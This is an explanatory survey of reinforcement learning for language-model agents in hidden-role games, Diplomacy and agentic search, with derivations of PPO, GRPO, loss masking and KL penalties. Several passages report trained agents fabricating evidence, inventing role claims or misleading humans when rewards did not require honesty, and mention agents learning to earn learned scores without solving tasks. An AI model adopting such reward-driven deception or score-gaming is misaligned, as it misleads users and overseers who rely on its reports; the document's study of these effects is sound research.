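# Reinforcement learning for strategic behaviour in language-model agents: social deduction games and agentic search

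## What the method is and the two kinds of task it is used on

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers first applied it to language models mainly to improve single replies, for example by making answers more helpful. They now also apply it to models that take many actions in a row, where the result of one action changes what the next should be. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this agentic reinforcement learning in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of over five hundred works.

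Two kinds of task have become common tests of strategic behaviour in language-model agents. In a social deduction game, some players hide their roles and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. In agentic search, a model answers a question by making a series of queries, choosing each one based on earlier results.

### From language model to agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the network's weights (its numerical parameters) by training it to predict the next token across very large collections of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue a text, but its output doesn't trigger any actions.

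A language model becomes an agent when a program connects its output to an environment and feeds the results back. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness. The harness writes the prompt, reads the model's reply, carries out any action in it, and adds the outcome to the next prompt. One pass through this loop is a turn.

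*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for a hidden-role game. At each decision, the software builds a prompt from the rules, the player's private information and the public transcript. The model replies in ordinary language, and a parser extracts a machine-readable action, such as a vote or a team proposal. If the parser finds no valid action, the software records a format failure. If that phase of the game is public, the software adds the reply to the transcript. The same model weights can play different roles, such as werewolf or villager, depending on the prompt.

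An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its next words or action, given everything it has seen. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$, where $a$ is the action, $h$ the history and $\theta$ the weights. Because the model draws at random from these probabilities, it can act differently given the same history, and training depends on that variation.

A developer can change an agent's behaviour by changing its prompt or its weights. Instructions, worked examples or notes from earlier attempts can be added to the prompt, and the new behaviour lasts as long as that text stays there. If the developer changes the weights, the new behaviour carries over into later games and possibly into unrelated tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues count both as learning from feedback. The experiments that matter most here change the weights.

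### Imitating examples and learning from scores

The older way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and adjust the model so that the demonstrated words become more probable. A model trained this way on transcripts of Werewolf games will learn to talk like the weak players as well as the strong ones. Good demonstrations are also hard to obtain in large numbers, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues point out, and for many tasks none exist.

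Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of demonstrations. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule assigns each a number, and an algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the average score of several attempts at the same task. No one has to know in detail what a good attempt looks like, but there must be a way to score it, and the model has to succeed at least occasionally. If every attempt at a task fails with the same score, the scores contain no information about which behaviour to prefer.

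A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to the final result. When the task is a single reply, the rollout is one prompt and one response. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates the multi-turn case with TextWorld, a text adventure where the agent writes "go south" and the environment replies that the agent is in front of a garden. The paper treats this reply as an observation, a partial description of a world whose full state is hidden from the agent. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The action "go south" is several tokens long, but the environment executes it only when the command is complete, so the natural place to attach a reward is the end of a turn.

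An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of a rollout. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a framework for training agents on long tasks, the environment returns a score between 0 and 1 after the last turn for how fully the agent completed the task. An intermediate reward is a score given during the rollout for a single step, message or belief. In a hidden-role game, the training software has a record of who the werewolves are, so it can prompt the agent for its suspicions halfway through and score them immediately.

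In the survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues, the goal of training is to make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible. Written out turn by turn, that quantity is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right].$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's action on the first turn, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on up to the last turn, $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the rollouts that a policy with weights $\theta$ might produce. With a pure outcome reward, every term except the last is zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a win worth 1 point on the tenth turn contributes about 0.39. For a single reply, $T = 1$ and the formula reduces to the reply's expected score.

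### Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us

All three games set a small group whose members know one another's roles against a larger group whose members do not.

In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the werewolves are the small group and the villagers are the large one. The game alternates between night, when the werewolves secretly kill a player, and day, when the survivors debate and vote to eliminate a suspect. Some villagers have special powers. The seer, for instance, can learn another player's true identity during the night. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves usually win once there are as many of them as villagers. One Night Werewolf has only one night, one discussion and one vote. It adds the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins with the werewolf side, and so has reason to draw votes away from the werewolf.

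No players are eliminated in Avalon. Good and evil players go through up to five missions. For each mission, a leader proposes a team and all players vote on whether to approve it. The members of an approved team then secretly choose to support or sabotage the mission, and one act of sabotage is usually enough to make it fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at which player is Merlin, a good player who has known from the start who is evil. Evil wins if the guess is right, and good wins otherwise. Merlin must therefore steer the group without showing how much he knows. The ordinary good players, the Servants, have only votes, proposals and mission results to go on.

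Language-model experiments use simplified text versions of the video game Among Us. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar et al., 2025) presents a version whose standard game has four crewmates and one imposter, who move through a two-by-two grid of rooms. Players see only what happens in their own room. Each crewmate has four tasks to complete and sees nothing while working on one. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room but must then wait before killing again. Anyone who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion in which each living player speaks twice, in random order, in messages of at most 20 tokens. The living players then vote, and the player with the most votes is ejected unless there is a tie or abstention wins. The crewmates win if they finish all their tasks or eject the imposter. The imposter wins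 when only one crewmate is left.

The games differ in how much hard evidence players can use in discussion. As Sarkar and colleagues note, players in Mafia make statements that nobody can falsify, whereas a crewmate in Among Us may have seen the killing, or seen someone leave the room where the body was. Avalon lies somewhere between, since votes and mission results are public but the reasons behind them are not.

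### A search question in two steps

The second kind of task is agentic search. For example, an agent with access to a search engine might be asked for the nationality of the director of the film *Black Orpheus*.

On the first turn, the agent searches for the film's director. The result describes a 1959 film set in Rio de Janeiro and names Marcel Camus as its director. On the second turn, the agent searches for Marcel Camus and finds that he was French. It then answers "French". A program checks that this matches the stored correct answer, and the rollout receives an outcome reward of 1.

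Unless the model learned the director's name in pretraining, it needs the first search result to write the second query. An agent that stopped after one search might well answer "Brazilian", based on the setting, and score 0. Developers also cap the number of actions in a rollout with a turn budget, $T$. If the budget allowed only one search, the agent would have to guess.

The single score applies to every step the agent took to reach its answer. Suppose the second query was badly worded and returned nothing useful, but the model happened to recall that Camus was French. The answer is still right, so the reward is 1. Training then makes the bad query more likely along with the good one.

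### What the tasks share and where they differ

In both social deduction games and agentic search, the agent has incomplete information. It does not know the other players' roles in a game or the content of unread documents in a search. Both tasks also take many turns, and the decisive score tends to come late, so the training method has to determine which earlier actions contributed to that score.

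This is harder in the games. Sarkar and colleagues observe that a crewmate can vote correctly and still lose, or vote for the wrong player and win because most of the others got it right. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues got unsteady results when they rewarded agents only for winning. They attribute this to the same problem, since a win or a loss also reflects other players' mistakes and chance events. In the search example, the agent was the only one making decisions.

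The larger difference is in how the environment responds. A fixed collection of documents contains the same text whatever the agent asks, though some of it may be false or planted to mislead. A Werewolf player who is accused can deny the accusation, accuse the accuser or invent an alibi. Players who are in training can also change from one game to the next, so an accusation that worked early in training may stop working later. Experimenters can prevent this by keeping the opponents' weights fixed, as Zhang, Zhai and colleagues did in most of their experiments, but even fixed opponents respond to what the agent says during a game.

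The survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues divides an agent's output into text, which doesn't change the outside world, and actions such as search calls, which fetch information or change something. This division suits search well but fits social deduction badly, because what an agent says to the other players is often its most consequential move.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers often describe strategies that appear during training as emergent. The word can mean three things, and a behaviour may be emergent in one sense but not another. For example, Sarkar and colleagues use the word for several behaviours in their Among Us experiment, including crewmates directly accusing suspects and offering evidence.

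It can mean that nobody demonstrated the behaviour. This is true of the crewmates in the sense that their training used no recordings of humans playing the game. But the underlying model was pretrained on large amounts of human writing, which must contain many accusations.

It can also mean that nobody explicitly rewarded the behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues rewarded a crewmate's message when it made the other crewmates more confident about who the real imposter was. They did not specifically reward accusations or evidence, but naming the imposter is one of the most direct ways to earn that reward, so it is unsurprising that the crewmates learned to do it. The reward also did not require messages to be true, and the trained crewmates sometimes made up their evidence.

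The strictest meaning is that the behaviour was absent from the original model, and the experiment gives a reason to be cautious about claiming this. Imposters trained against the crewmates tried to shift blame by accusing someone else. The researchers also observed this, to a smaller degree, in imposters run by the untrained model playing against strong crewmates, though they give no counts. They attribute it to the model copying the manner of the players who had spoken before it. This suggests that whether a behaviour seems absent depends on which players the original model is tested with. Among other untrained players, whose messages were mostly unfocused, an imposter would have had few accusations to copy.

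A reader can check the first two meanings against a description of the training. The third requires evidence about the original model. It also raises the question of whether training creates a strategy or makes an existing one more frequent, which matters for every result in this field.

How the method works gives some reason to expect the latter. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, so a strategy the model never tries is never rewarded. A large increase in how often the model uses a strategy can also look like a new skill. If the original model used a trick in 1 game out of 100, someone who watched ten of its games would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. If the trained model then used the trick in half its games, that person might think it was new.

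Prompting experiments also give direct evidence that models have ability they don't use. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues told untrained models playing the villagers' side in Werewolf to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles and to plan the effect of each message. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 24% to 37% without changing its weights, but GLM-4-9B's rose by only 3 percentage points.

Training may still create new behaviour. Small adjustments add up, and the trained model may produce long sequences of moves that the original would almost never have put together, even if each move was familiar. Stronger opponents may also put it in situations the original never met. To test whether training created a strategy or only made an existing one more likely, researchers have to compare the trained model with the original and give the original many attempts at the same task, because a strategy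 it can find in a thousand tries was already within its reach.

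## Deciding which part of the agent learns

A player in a negotiation or hidden-role game has to choose both a move and the words that go with it. Developers can keep a language model's weights fixed and train a separate decision-maker, usually much smaller, to steer it, or they can train the language model itself to handle both strategy and speech. The best-known early systems separated strategy from speech, but most later ones use the same model for both.

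### Cicero: a planner that steers a dialogue model

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each commanding a European power, compete for territories called supply centres. Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. All players then submit their orders at the same time, and can break any promises they made. A unit can support another player's unit, so alliances matter a great deal. Players have to guess who will keep their word, even though nobody has a hidden role.

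*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's agent for the game. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned to talk purely by imitation, from 40,408 online games containing about 12.9 million messages. The researchers labelled each message with an intent, meaning the moves that sender and recipient would most probably make if the conversation ended there. Training on messages and intents together taught the model to turn planned moves into a suitable message.

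During play, a planning module supplies the intent. It starts from a model that imitates human players and predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. The planner then corrects these predictions for self-interest. It assumes that player $i$ picks a policy $\pi_i$ that maximises

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the expected value of the policy given what the others do, $\tau_i$ is the human-imitation policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the first distribution is from the second. A larger $\lambda$ keeps predictions closer to the human-imitation policy. Suppose the imitation model gives an ally a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to that ally than holding still. With the other players' behaviour held fixed, $\lambda = 0.1$ raises the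 predicted chance to about 40%, and $\lambda = 0.05$ raises it to about 65%. A promise of peace lowers the predicted chance of an attack, and a strong incentive to attack raises it again, so Cicero uses no separate lie detector during play.

Cicero then chooses its best orders given these predictions. It passes those orders to the dialogue model, along with whichever of the recipient's plausible orders would help Cicero most. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict these orders or reveal too much. Cicero repeats the whole calculation whenever it sends or receives a message.

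Cicero uses reinforcement learning only for its planner, which needs to estimate how much a board position is worth. It learned to do this through self-play, or playing against copies of itself, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. An earlier self-play agent trained without human data had reached superhuman strength in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it did not play the way human allies expected. Cicero's self-play games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. The researchers instead relied on the imitation model to reflect how conversation usually coordinates human moves.

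Meta's team entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The researchers suspect that limiting negotiation to five minutes a turn helped hide Cicero's occasional blunders.

### How much Cicero's talk contributed

The league scores do not separate good planning from good talking. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them, first by having copies of Cicero play each other. In each of 180 games, three copies could send messages and four could not. Allowing only messages about game actions helped most, but it added just 0.2 or so supply centres compared with sending random messages, and the uncertainty range included zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.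 This is good evidence that the copies gained little from talking to one another, but people may treat a silent or incoherent player much worse than a copy of Cicero would.

The same researchers then ran 24 games with human players who knew that a bot was taking part. Cicero won 20, though copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than humans did with each of the seven powers. As Turkey, it averaged 6.9 supply centres, compared with 1.1 for humans.

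To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation and checked whether the player later adopted someone else's suggestion instead. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9%. Part of the gap may be due to distrust of a machine, because players became fairly good at identifying Cicero as a game went on.

The evidence on deception is harder to interpret. An automatic detector that compared promised moves with final orders flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans as broken promises, against 1.5% of messages between humans. Only about half of the flags were correct, however, and the detector missed vaguer betrayals, such as agreeing to an alliance and then ignoring it. Human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of messages from other humans. But they caught only five of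 the 45 lies that humans admitted telling each other, so their suspicions were a poor guide.

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's dialogue largely honest, and they designed it to be so by always giving the dialogue model the moves Cicero was planning at that moment. However, the planner can choose different moves later in the turn, which can make an earlier promise false. The filter against revealing too much also blocks messages that would warn a neighbour of an attack. Cicero could therefore mislead people without ever generating a message in order to lie.

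*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests language models in the same game, interprets these findings as evidence that Cicero won mainly through strategy. This fits Cicero's design, in which reinforcement learning improved the part that chose moves, while the part that wrote messages had only learned to imitate the people in its training data.

### A fixed model proposes, a small network chooses

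Cicero's planner could compare moves because the rules of Diplomacy define them. In Werewolf, the most important moves are statements, which the rules don't list. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a short list of options at each decision, and a small network learns to pick one.

They wanted to correct a predictable bias. In one test, a lone werewolf faced the Seer and the Doctor (who can protect one player each night), and all three knew one another's roles. The werewolf should choose its victim at random, because a Doctor who can guess the target will protect that player. As the werewolf, GPT-3.5 chose to kill the Doctor in nine out of ten attempts.

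The agent makes each decision in three steps:

1. The language model guesses every player's role and rates its confidence. The software files statements by trusted players as potential truths and statements by suspected werewolves as potential deceptions.
2. The language model proposes three actions, following an instruction to make them strategically different. A werewolf's options might be to accuse the likely Seer, to cast doubt on someone else, or to say little.
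3. The small network receives numerical representations of the situation and the three options, and draws one option at random from the probabilities it has learned.

Only the small network learned. Its main reward was 100 points for a win and minus 100 for a loss, with small bonuses for events such as a correct vote. It trained with a varied population of opponents and teammates, including its own earlier versions and language-model agents with fixed playing styles.

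In games with seven players, two of them werewolves, the researchers placed one test player among six copies of the trained agent. Another copy in that seat won 30% of its games on the villagers' side and 70% as a werewolf. An agent that only deduced roles and then produced a single action won 25% and 61%, and human players won 28% and 67%. When the other six players were human, the trained agent won 36% and 67%, and a human in the same seat won 38% and 66%. These results cover only one seat in seven. Each figure comes from 100 games, with reported uncertainties of three to eight percentage points, so the agent and the humans are too close to rank.

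A further comparison shows that the gain came from the trained network. When the language model chose among the three options, the agent's win rates were 23% and 61%, almost the same as the 22% and 61% it achieved with no options to choose from. Proposing more varied actions made little difference by itself, because the model's choices among them had the same bias. The network also helped models it had not trained with, raising GPT-4's average win rate from 23% to 35% and that of LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model, from 14% to 19%.

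Training a selector left some of the language model's faults in place. Werewolf agents sometimes accidentally revealed their role, or claimed to be the Doctor one day and forgot the claim the next. The selector reduced these mistakes by choosing another option, but it could not correct a statement.

### Feeding the strategy back into the language model

The selector is also limited to what the model proposes. Suppose each proposal has a 1% chance of containing a particular useful bluff. If the three proposals are independent, at least one contains the bluff about 3% of the time, so even a perfect selector could use it no more often than that. Asking for different options helps, but only within the range of what the model already tends to write.

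*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem with latent space policy optimization. The method alternates between working out a strategy in a simplified game and training the language model to speak in line with it.

First, the open-weight model Llama-3-8B plays 1,000 games against itself and proposes three statements at each speaking turn. An embedding model turns every statement into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar statements. The clustering starts with three groups for the werewolf's statements and two for the other roles'. One group might hold the statements in which a werewolf poses as an ordinary villager.

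The researchers then treat each group as a single move. This turns free conversation into a game with a short list of moves, which they can solve using counterfactual regret minimization, a method known from poker. It plays the simplified game over and over and keeps a running total for every move:

$$R_{\text{new}}(a) = R_{\text{old}}(a) + \big[v(a) - v(\sigma)\big].$$

Here $R(a)$ is the total for move $a$, $v(\sigma)$ is the player's expected result from following its current strategy $\sigma$, and $v(a)$ is its expected result from making move $a$ instead. Moves with a high positive total become more frequent. If posing as the Seer keeps giving the werewolf a better expected result than its current strategy, the total for that move rises and the werewolf poses as the Seer more often.

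Finally, the researchers use the result to train the language model through direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The groups' regret values determine which statement in a pair is preferred. (The paper says that lower regret is better, but its formula implies the reverse, so the two passages may use different sign conventions.) The updated model plays new games, the researchers add one group per role, and the cycle repeats.

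Over three cycles, the werewolves' win rate against the final version rose from 54% to 73%, and the village side's from 18% to 27%. At first, one group of statements consisted of werewolves accidentally revealing themselves. That group disappeared, and later groups contained invented Seer results and attempts to shift suspicion away from an accused teammate. The model saw no demonstrations of these lies during this training, but the researchers charted only 100 games at each stage, so the original model might already have been able to produce them.

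The new agent improved only slightly on the 2023 agent. It won 73% of its games as werewolves and 27% as villagers, compared with 69% and 25% for the older agent, with margins of error of roughly ten points on each figure. A comparison within the new system isolates the effect of changing the weights. After one cycle, the fine-tuned agent won 70% as werewolves and 30% as villagers, while a version with the same learned strategy but an unchanged language model, given example statements in its prompt, won 63% and 25%. These margins also overlap, so the argument about missing proposals is a stronger reason to update the model than these win rates are.

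### Cost, control and the move to training the model itself

A selector takes little computation to update and can steer a model whose weights are not public. Generating its training games can still take a lot of computation, since the language model has to deduce roles and write options at every decision. The 2025 method saves computation at a different stage, because solving the simplified game requires no text. Cicero needed a large collection of human conversations and heavy computation. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *DipLLM* that its self-play used up to 448 graphics processors. They fine-tuned a language model to choose moves in Diplomacy without negotiation and report beating Cicero with 1.5% of its training data, a proportion they estimated from processor use. Their model's training examples came from an older Diplomacy program and a search algorithm related to Cicero's,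 so it did not find its strategy unaided.

Splitting the agent into separate parts gives a developer more control over what it says. In Cicero, a developer can read the intent, compare it with the message and block the message if the two don't match. Experts judged 93% of the dialogue model's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, against 76% for a version that saw neither the intent nor the board. A developer can also inspect the 2023 Werewolf agent's three candidate statements, though no rule requires them to be true. When training changes the language model itself, there may be no separate record of the plan, and honesty depends on which behaviour is rewarded. The Among Us crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained in this way sometimes invented evidence.

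That control limits the agent to a fixed set of moves. Xu, Yu and colleagues also built a Werewolf agent modelled on Cicero, with a list of 13 actions such as "claim to be the Seer". None of these actions reliably produced a defence of an accused teammate, and the agent lost to the one that wrote its own options.

The reasons for keeping the parts separate have also weakened. Cicero's designers used intents partly so that a small dialogue model would not have to learn which moves were legal or wise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* offers software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Researchers can now start with open models that already converse and follow rules, and adjust them directly. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, for example, train models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters on several hidden-role games without giving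 them a list of permitted statements. Training can then make the model more likely to produce a useful statement in the first place. But the learning problem is larger, because a selector only has to learn which of three options to take, whereas training the whole model requires turning one win or loss into adjustments for every token the model wrote.

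## Computing the update when a task takes many turns

Reinforcement learning has to turn one result, such as a lost game or a correct answer, into a change in billions of weights. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the probability of each token the agent wrote. The calculation is fairly simple for a single reply. It is harder for a rollout with many turns, because much of the text comes from the environment and there is only one final score for dozens of separate decisions.

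### The policy gradient

A rollout alternates between actions and observations:

$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T).$$

Here $a_t$ is everything the model writes on turn $t$, and $o_t$ is the text that comes back, such as a search result or another player's message. The history $h_t$ is the task plus everything that happened before $a_t$. The probability of the whole rollout is a product with two factors per turn:

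$$P_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the model's policy, which depends on the weights $\theta$. The second describes the environment, which does not.

Training tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the rollout's total reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ gives the direction in which to change the weights so that $J$ rises fastest. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient becomes an average over rollouts:

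$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

A trainer can estimate an average by running the agent a number of times. Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum, which separates the policy from the environment. The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero and they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

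The trainer therefore does not need to model how the search engine ranks documents or why another player lied. If the other players are copies of the same model, trainers normally treat their messages as observations too, and train each copy on its own rollout. An action's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the formula applies to every token the model wrote.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy. If an agent wins 90% of its games, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the formula above reinforces everything the agent did in every win, and the losses contribute nothing. With $b = 0.9$, a win counts as +0.1 and a loss as −0.9, so each loss has nine times the weight of a win. The baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all rollouts sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla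 \log P_\theta] = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. In hidden-role games, where one side may win far more often than the other, trainers can keep a separate baseline for each role.

The advantage, $A$, is the reward minus the baseline. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the resulting estimator, the average of $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, among the most common in the field.

### Masking text that the model did not write

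A language model computes a probability for every token in its context, including those it only read. Updating on the whole transcript would therefore also change the probability the model assigns to the search results. After a successful rollout, the model would become more likely to write encyclopedia passages itself, even though the derivation excludes those tokens from the gradient.

Developers prevent this with a loss mask (the loss is the quantity that training minimises, here the negative of the objective). The mask assigns each token $y_k$ a value $I(y_k)$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if it came from outside. Only tokens with a value of 1 enter the update. In the *Black Orpheus* example, the mask excludes the passage naming Marcel Camus as the director from the update but keeps the query that found it. The model still reads the passage in its context and can learn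 to use it.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the mask's effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Across seven datasets, the model gave the exact stored answer to an average of 43.1% of questions with the mask and 34.3% without it. The masked version did better on every dataset. *CriticSearch* (2025), another method for training search agents, also lets only reasoning, queries and final answers affect the weights.

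When the model writes neither a query nor an answer, Jin and colleagues' software inserts a first-person sentence into the transcript about having made a mistake. The model did not write that sentence, so it should be masked for the same reason as search results.

### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient assumes that the current weights produced the rollouts. Generating rollouts is slow, however, so trainers like to take several update steps on each batch, and the weights have already changed after the first step. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the subject of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), allows for this by tracking how far each token's probability has moved:

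$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid c_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid c_k)}.$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the transcript, $c_k$ is all the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. For each token, PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_k A_k,\; \text{clip}(\rho_k, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_k\big).$$

$A_k$ is the token's advantage. The clip function limits $\rho_k$ to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$, replacing any value outside it with the nearest limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 10%. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 12% if the advantage is positive, or once it falls to 8% if the advantage is negative.

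Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms lets the update correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. If the probability of a good token has fallen to 7%, the unclipped term is smaller, so the update still raises that probability.

Clipping limits the incentive to change a token's probability but does not limit the change itself, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. All tokens share the same weights, so an update aimed at one token can still push another token's probability outside the clipping range.

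PPO usually computes advantages with a value function, or critic. This is a second network that takes an unfinished transcript and predicts the reward still to come. The trainer fits it by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and estimates of the actual return.

### GRPO's group baseline and the KL penalty

For language models, the critic is expensive. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the model in training. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no critic, because its baseline comes from the group of $G$ attempts at the same task:

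$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}.$$

$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the trainer then has to hold two sets of weights in memory instead of three, one for the current model and one for a fixed reference model.

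With the mask included, GRPO computes the following quantity for each rollout and maximises its expected average over the $G$ rollouts in the group:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k:\,I(y_{i,k})=1}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,k}A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,k}\Big).$$

$N_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$, and the sum runs over those tokens only. The ratio $\rho_{i,k}$ has the same meaning as in PPO. The advantage $A_i$ has no token index because every token in the rollout receives the same value.

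The last term is the KL penalty, with a weight of $\beta$. It uses the same measure of distance as Cicero's planner, but compares the trained model with a reference model, usually the one that existed before reinforcement learning:

$$D_{i,k} = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid c_{i,k}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c_{i,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid c_{i,k})}.$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. If the reference model assigns 50% probability to each of two words and the trained model assigns them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty at that position is about 0.0037. The mask applies here too, so the penalty excludes the trained model's predictions for tokens within search results.

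Clipping restrains how far the model moves from the version that produced the latest batch, so small changes can still add up over thousands of batches. The KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the same fixed model throughout training. A high $\beta$ helps preserve the original model's language and habits, but also makes it harder for the model to adopt an unfamiliar strategy. Some trainers leave the KL penalty out, and Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe it as optional.

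Dividing by $N_i$ also makes the penalty on each token of a failed rollout smaller as the rollout gets longer, so an agent can reduce that penalty by writing more. *OR Else* (2026) credits Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, with identifying this kind of bias towards longer responses. The objective in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

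### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose an agent attempts a search question eight times and succeeds twice. Successes score 1 and failures 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2(1-0.25)^2 + 6(0-0.25)^2}{8}} = 0.433.$$

Each successful rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each failed one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers it for every token in the six failures. Software that divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* mentions this among other differences in convention.

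The rarer a success is within its group, the larger its advantage. With one success in eight, the advantage of that success rises to +2.65. Some researchers regard this as a distortion because groups with nearly uniform results can then have an outsized effect on the weights. They skip the division by $\sigma$, so the advantages in the first example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the reference.

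On hard tasks, every attempt in a group usually fails at first. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability $0.98^8 \approx 0.85$, so about 85 groups in 100 provide no training signal about the task. With 64 attempts per task, this falls to about 27 in 100, but each group takes eight times as much compute to generate.

A solution that takes less compute is to raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 55,600 successful transcripts from a stronger model, to teach it the basics of reasoning and using tools. They also made the reward less coarse by using a separate reward model to score the quality of each rollout from 0 to 1, then adding 0.3 times that score to the correctness score. Failed attempts with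 different quality scores then have different advantages, even in a group with no successes.

The quality scores raised accuracy on the 103 text-only questions in GAIA, a benchmark for agents with tools, from 34.0% to 36.9%, a gain of three questions. Accuracy reached 43.7% when the reward model also wrote critiques during training and the agent used them to make second attempts, so the larger gain did not come from the scores alone. Any learned score also adds a new risk, because the agent can learn to earn high scores without solving the task.

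### One score for every turn

An agent might search for the director of *Black Orpheus*, find Marcel Camus, and then answer "Brazilian" without checking his nationality. The first query was right, but with the numbers above it receives an advantage of −0.58, the same as the careless answer. A bad query can also be rewarded when the answer happens to be right. *Self-Credit* (2026) and *AgentOPSD* (2026) both start from this credit problem.

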